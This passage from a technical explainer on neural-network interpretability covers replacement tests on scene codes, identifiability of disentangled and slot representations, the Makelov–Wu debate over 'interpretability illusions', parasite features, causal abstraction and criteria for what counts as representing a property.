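| The code lacks the property | Compare the codes of pictures that differ only in the cube's colour, and fit a flexible probe | The codes don't differ, or the probe does no better than its controls |
| The network ignores the property | Run it on the re-rendered picture | A probe detects the new colour, but the output doesn't follow |
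| The editor wrote poor values | Copy the values from the re-rendered picture into the same place | The edit now works |
| The edit was in the wrong place | Copy the values for other layers, patches or blocks, one at a time | One of them works alone |
| The network has redundant copies | Copy the values for several places at once | They work together but not alone |

Position in Rayworld fits the third row because edits built from probes failed, but copying a code from a rerun with the new history worked. Redundancy is harder to find because the number of possible combinations of edits grows quickly. With three equally weighted copies of the colour, no single edit changes the majority, but any two do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also mentions backup components, which are normally inactive but start working when an edit changes another part.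 Probing the later layers after the edit can help, since the old colour may reappear there.

An edit can also fail for two reasons the table leaves out. The decoder may override a correct code, or the edit may specify something that had no meaning in training, such as a piece of the wrong colour in Othello without flips. A failed edit by itself is therefore weak evidence that a code lacks a property.

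### Pictures alone do not determine what a code separates

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training a network on pictures without labels can't guarantee that its code separates the properties. Such training therefore isn't a sure way to reduce the testing needed.

A rotation of two variables shows the problem. Let c be an object's colour on a scale from blue to red, and let p be its horizontal position. Suppose they vary independently across the training scenes, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A code that stores c and p separates the two properties. Now rotate it by 45 degrees:

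u = (c + p)/√2 and v = (p − c)/√2

The new variables are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder can recover the colour c = (u − v)/√2 and the position p = (u + v)/√2 from them, and then draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. The pictures therefore give no reason to prefer the first code over the second, even though raising u by 1 raises both the colour and the position by 0.71.

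The theorem holds for two or more independent variables whose distributions have densities. If the variables are uniform, one can transform each into a Gaussian, rotate them together, and then reverse the first transformation. In every case, the same pictures can be produced from infinitely many alternative codes in which each number depends on all the original variables.

The theorem still allows properties to be separated after training with the help of labels. In both the rotated code and the sum-and-difference code, a linear probe can find a direction that changes only the colour. The theorem also doesn't imply that training always fails. Locatello and colleagues point out that real scenes may have structure that a suitable network can exploit, but success then depends on assumptions about both the network and the data.

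The experiments in "Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" suggest that the methods of the time didn't reliably supply the right assumptions. They covered more than 12,000 trained models, using six methods, seven datasets, six settings per method and 50 random starts for each combination. The settings and random starts seemed to matter more than the method, and the experiments turned up no way to pick out the good models without labels. A successful edit in one trained network may therefore not carry over to another that differs only in its random start, so it is worth repeating replacement tests on several training runs.

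### When slots provably recover objects

Brady and colleagues proved that a network can recover objects without labels, given assumptions about how scenes produce pictures rather than about how often properties occur. Each learned slot then contains all the information about one object and none about any other.

| Assumption | In plain words | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | Each pixel depends on at most one object | Reflections, translucent objects, shadows, and the edges where one object hides another |
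| Irreducibility | No object divides into parts that depend on entirely separate information | A fixed background whose wall and floor change colour independently |
| Smooth invertibility | Each picture comes from exactly one code, and small changes in one give small changes in the other | Fully hidden objects, properties with a few fixed values, and slots that can swap places without changing the picture |
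| Full support | Every combination of properties can occur | Two solid objects can't be in the same place |
| Equal size | The learned slots have just enough numbers to describe the objects | Most slot models have larger slots |

The learned network also has to reconstruct the pictures perfectly, and its decoder has to draw each pixel from only one slot.

We can see why this works by counting the numbers each slot needs. Suppose our cube and sphere each have a colour and two coordinates, and the code has two slots of three numbers. If slot 1 draws the sphere and half the cube, and slot 2 draws the other half, both slots need the cube's colour and position. Slot 1 therefore needs six numbers but has only three. The network could keep the missing information in slot 2, but then some pixels would depend on both slots, which the assumptions forbid. Irreducibility matters because it prevents the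 network from splitting an object's information neatly between its halves.

Brady and colleagues also tested Slot Attention and two other models on pictures of simple shapes with five properties. Each slot had 16 numbers, so the equal-size assumption didn't hold. Models that reconstructed the pictures better and kept the slots' pixels more separate generally recovered the objects better. But probes could still partly predict other objects from a slot. Brady and colleagues suspect that the slots contain extra information that the decoder ignores. If so, a transplanted slot could carry information about the donor scene that doesn't show in the picture but would affect a different decoder.

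Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not rule out two problems for replacement tests. It allows any smooth, reversible scrambling inside a slot, so colour and position may still be mixed, as in the rotation. The scrambling may also differ between slots, so a vector that describes a green cylinder in slot 1 need not describe one in slot 2. Slot Attention avoids the second problem by using one format for all slots, but this shared format lets slots swap places, which breaks invertibility. Brady and colleagues expect the theorem can be adapted to such models.

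### Edits that work through an inactive pathway

Even when a network's structure is well understood, an edit can change its output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues describe a case where replacing a code's component along one direction changes the output, although that direction doesn't normally carry the property.

Suppose a block in the network contains two numbers, (h₁, h₂). Let x be +1 for a green cube and −1 for a red one. In every ordinary scene, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0. The colour also travels around the block by another route, and the decoder computes

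y = x + 2h₂

and draws green if y is positive. It ignores h₁, and h₂ never varies, so the block plays no part in choosing the colour.

Now we take the direction halfway between the two numbers' axes, (1, 1)/√2, and replace the red recipient's value along it with the green donor's. The donor's code, (1, 0), has the value 0.71 along this direction, and the recipient's code, (−1, 0), has the value −0.71. To raise the recipient's value by 1.41, we add 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to its code, which gives (0, 1).

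| What we replace in the block | Resulting code | y | Colour drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | Red |
| h₁ | (1, 0) | −1 | Red |
| h₂ | (−1, 0) | −1 | Red |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | −1 | Red |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 | Green |

The edit moves the difference between red and green from h₁, which does not affect the output, into h₂, which does. The colour changes only because the edit activates a pathway that is inactive for ordinary scenes.

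The table suggests two checks. One is to replace the whole block, which has no effect in this example. The other is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and repeat the edit with what is left. Here that is (0, 1), so the edit replaces the value of h₂, which also has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues applied both checks to GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences that mention Mary and John and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. To answer "Mary", the model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained one direction to carry this information in the hidden values of an MLP, a block that adds its output to the network's main stream, and another to carry it in the main stream itself. The middle column shows how much the edit reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100%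 means that the preference reversed on average.

| What they replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Main stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Main stream, direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Main stream, all values | 123.6% | 54.8% |

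In the MLP, replacing one direction nearly halved the preference, but replacing everything slightly increased it. In the main stream, all three edits reversed the preference. Makelov and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact a language model states even if that layer doesn't seem to store it. So a successful edit is weak evidence of where a network stores information.

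### The reply to Makelov

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about the geometry of the code. They mainly argue that the second check also rejects good directions. They treat the example above as a layer of three numbers, where h₃ = x carries the colour to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is clearly the right direction to edit. But after they remove the part of this direction that does not affect the output, only 20% of its effect remains.

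That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. If we scale this vector to length 1, as the formula for replacing a direction requires, it keeps its full effect, so the good direction passes the check. The bad direction then passes too, because removing the ignored part of either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The check works when we know that h₁ and h₂ form a separate block, but not when we treat all three numbers as one layer. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the directions is artificial in this small network, since rotating the layer can exchange their roles. They argue that real networks are different because the MLP and the main stream are separate components.

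Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. In their view, an edit that changes 4.2% of answers does not reveal any relevant structure, and a 50% reduction in preference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues chose their measure because several components may each contribute part of an answer, which is a fair reason not to rely on changed answers alone. Wu and colleagues' reply seems stronger on the experiment with facts, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair. Such a direction may only return the donor's answer, and testing it on other facts would show whether it does anything more general.

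The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 stores the order of the names, though. Wu and colleagues could change 70% of answers through the main stream but only 4% through the MLP, and they too conclude that the MLP contains hardly any of this information.

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise even without a part that the network ignores, because an edit can link any direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. In the language model Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues found an edit that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. In our scenes, a similar edit might copy "metal" from a donor and turn the recipient green. It would work consistently but wouldn't show that the network derives colour from material.

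One suggested check is to look at where unedited codes lie. In a test on sentences, the edited link between the number of the subject and the number of the verb was real, and the codes of singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. With a false link, the codes differed along one direction, but the output changed when a code moved along another, at right angles to it. For colour, the check would be whether the codes of real green cubes already lie where the edit has to move a red cube's code to make it green.

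### Causal abstraction and the choice of map

These disputes raise the question of what it means for a simpler description to capture how a network works. *Causal Abstraction* compares the network with a simple causal model. For our table, the model might have one variable for each property of each object and a rule for producing the output. The model abstracts the network if a map translates between their states so that changing a variable in the model gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the network and translating the outcome. A single object replacement tests this equivalence for one intervention.

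A variable in the model need not correspond to a single number in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with two pairs of inputs, where the task is to decide whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. Their network computes two numbers from the first pair,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise. The variable "the first pair is equal" therefore corresponds to whether h₁ = h₂, and neither number alone is enough to determine it. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no set of neurons that matched such a variable, but they did find a match after rotating the code.

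The theory therefore needs to allow some translation of the code, and the results depend on how much. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any network matches any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs form a countable set, as digital pictures do;
- different inputs always have different codes;
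- some code at each layer can produce each output;
- the network has enough numbers, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Because every input has its own code, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the code and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After an exchange, it can return any code that gives the required output, so the map performs the computation that is attributed to the network.

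This also happens in practice, even without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which can't complete sentences like those about Mary and John. They tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names, and the edited models' outputs matched its predictions in every test case. With linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only after the model had learned the task. The flexible maps did badly on test sentences with names absent from training, so they had probably learned something about particular names rather than a general rule.

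The usual reply is to limit the allowed maps. Geiger and colleagues define when a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of maps, and compare the problem to older arguments by Putnam and Searle against naive theories of when a physical system performs a computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Sutter and colleagues accept that a restriction is necessary, but see no general principle for choosing it. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant properties linearly.

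Linear maps aren't a complete safeguard either. The false link between gender and verbs in *Parasite Features* needed only a rotation and a linear change in two dimensions. The paper proves that such a link exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. Even a limited map therefore needs testing on new cases and some evidence that the network normally uses the edited part.

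Some object replacements are more open to this objection than others. Exchanging whole slots requires matching slots to objects but no trained map. Exchanging a trained subspace uses a linear map. The inverse map in Rayworld was a neural network flexible enough to account for much of an edit's success by itself.

### What it takes to represent a property

Philosophers have proposed criteria for saying that part of a network represents something. Geiger and colleagues use three, which Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023 in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing*. For colour in a scene code, they come to this:

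- *Information*: this part of the code carries information about the object's colour.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: this part can be wrong about the colour.

Probes with good controls provide evidence for the first criterion. Replacement tests address the second, but the carry in addition shows that a successful edit isn't enough if the network barely depends on the edited part. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if it never reaches other parts of the system, because then it doesn't help explain behaviour.

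The third criterion requires that a representation can be in error, because otherwise "represents green" would mean no more than "occurs whenever this pattern occurs". Suppose a network receives an image of a white cube under a green lamp. The colour part of its code takes the value it normally has for green cubes, and the network outputs "green" as the cube's colour. It is natural to say that the code misrepresents the cube, and that this explains the wrong output.

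One can test that explanation by replacing the colour part of the code with its value from the same scene under a white lamp. If the answer changes to "white", the error was in that part. If it stays "green", either the error arose elsewhere or another part also contains the wrong colour. Assouel and colleagues similarly corrected wrong pointers in a vision-language model, but this fixed only some of the errors.

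Whether this counts as an error depends on how we describe the network. We could say that the code represents "green, or white under a green lamp", which would make it correct. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated description can fit the network exactly, so to find an error we have to prefer a simpler one that fits slightly less well. They suggest that simpler descriptions may give better predictions in general, or that a larger system may treat the deviation as a mistake and tend to correct it.

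Some accounts of representation don't require that misrepresentation be possible. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers this requirement redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so the possibility of error needn't be part of the test. It also objects to Harding's approach of judging representation one task at a time, because this makes the results less general.

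For scene codes, though, there is a practical reason to name the task, because two networks may receive the same code and only one of them may use the cube's colour.
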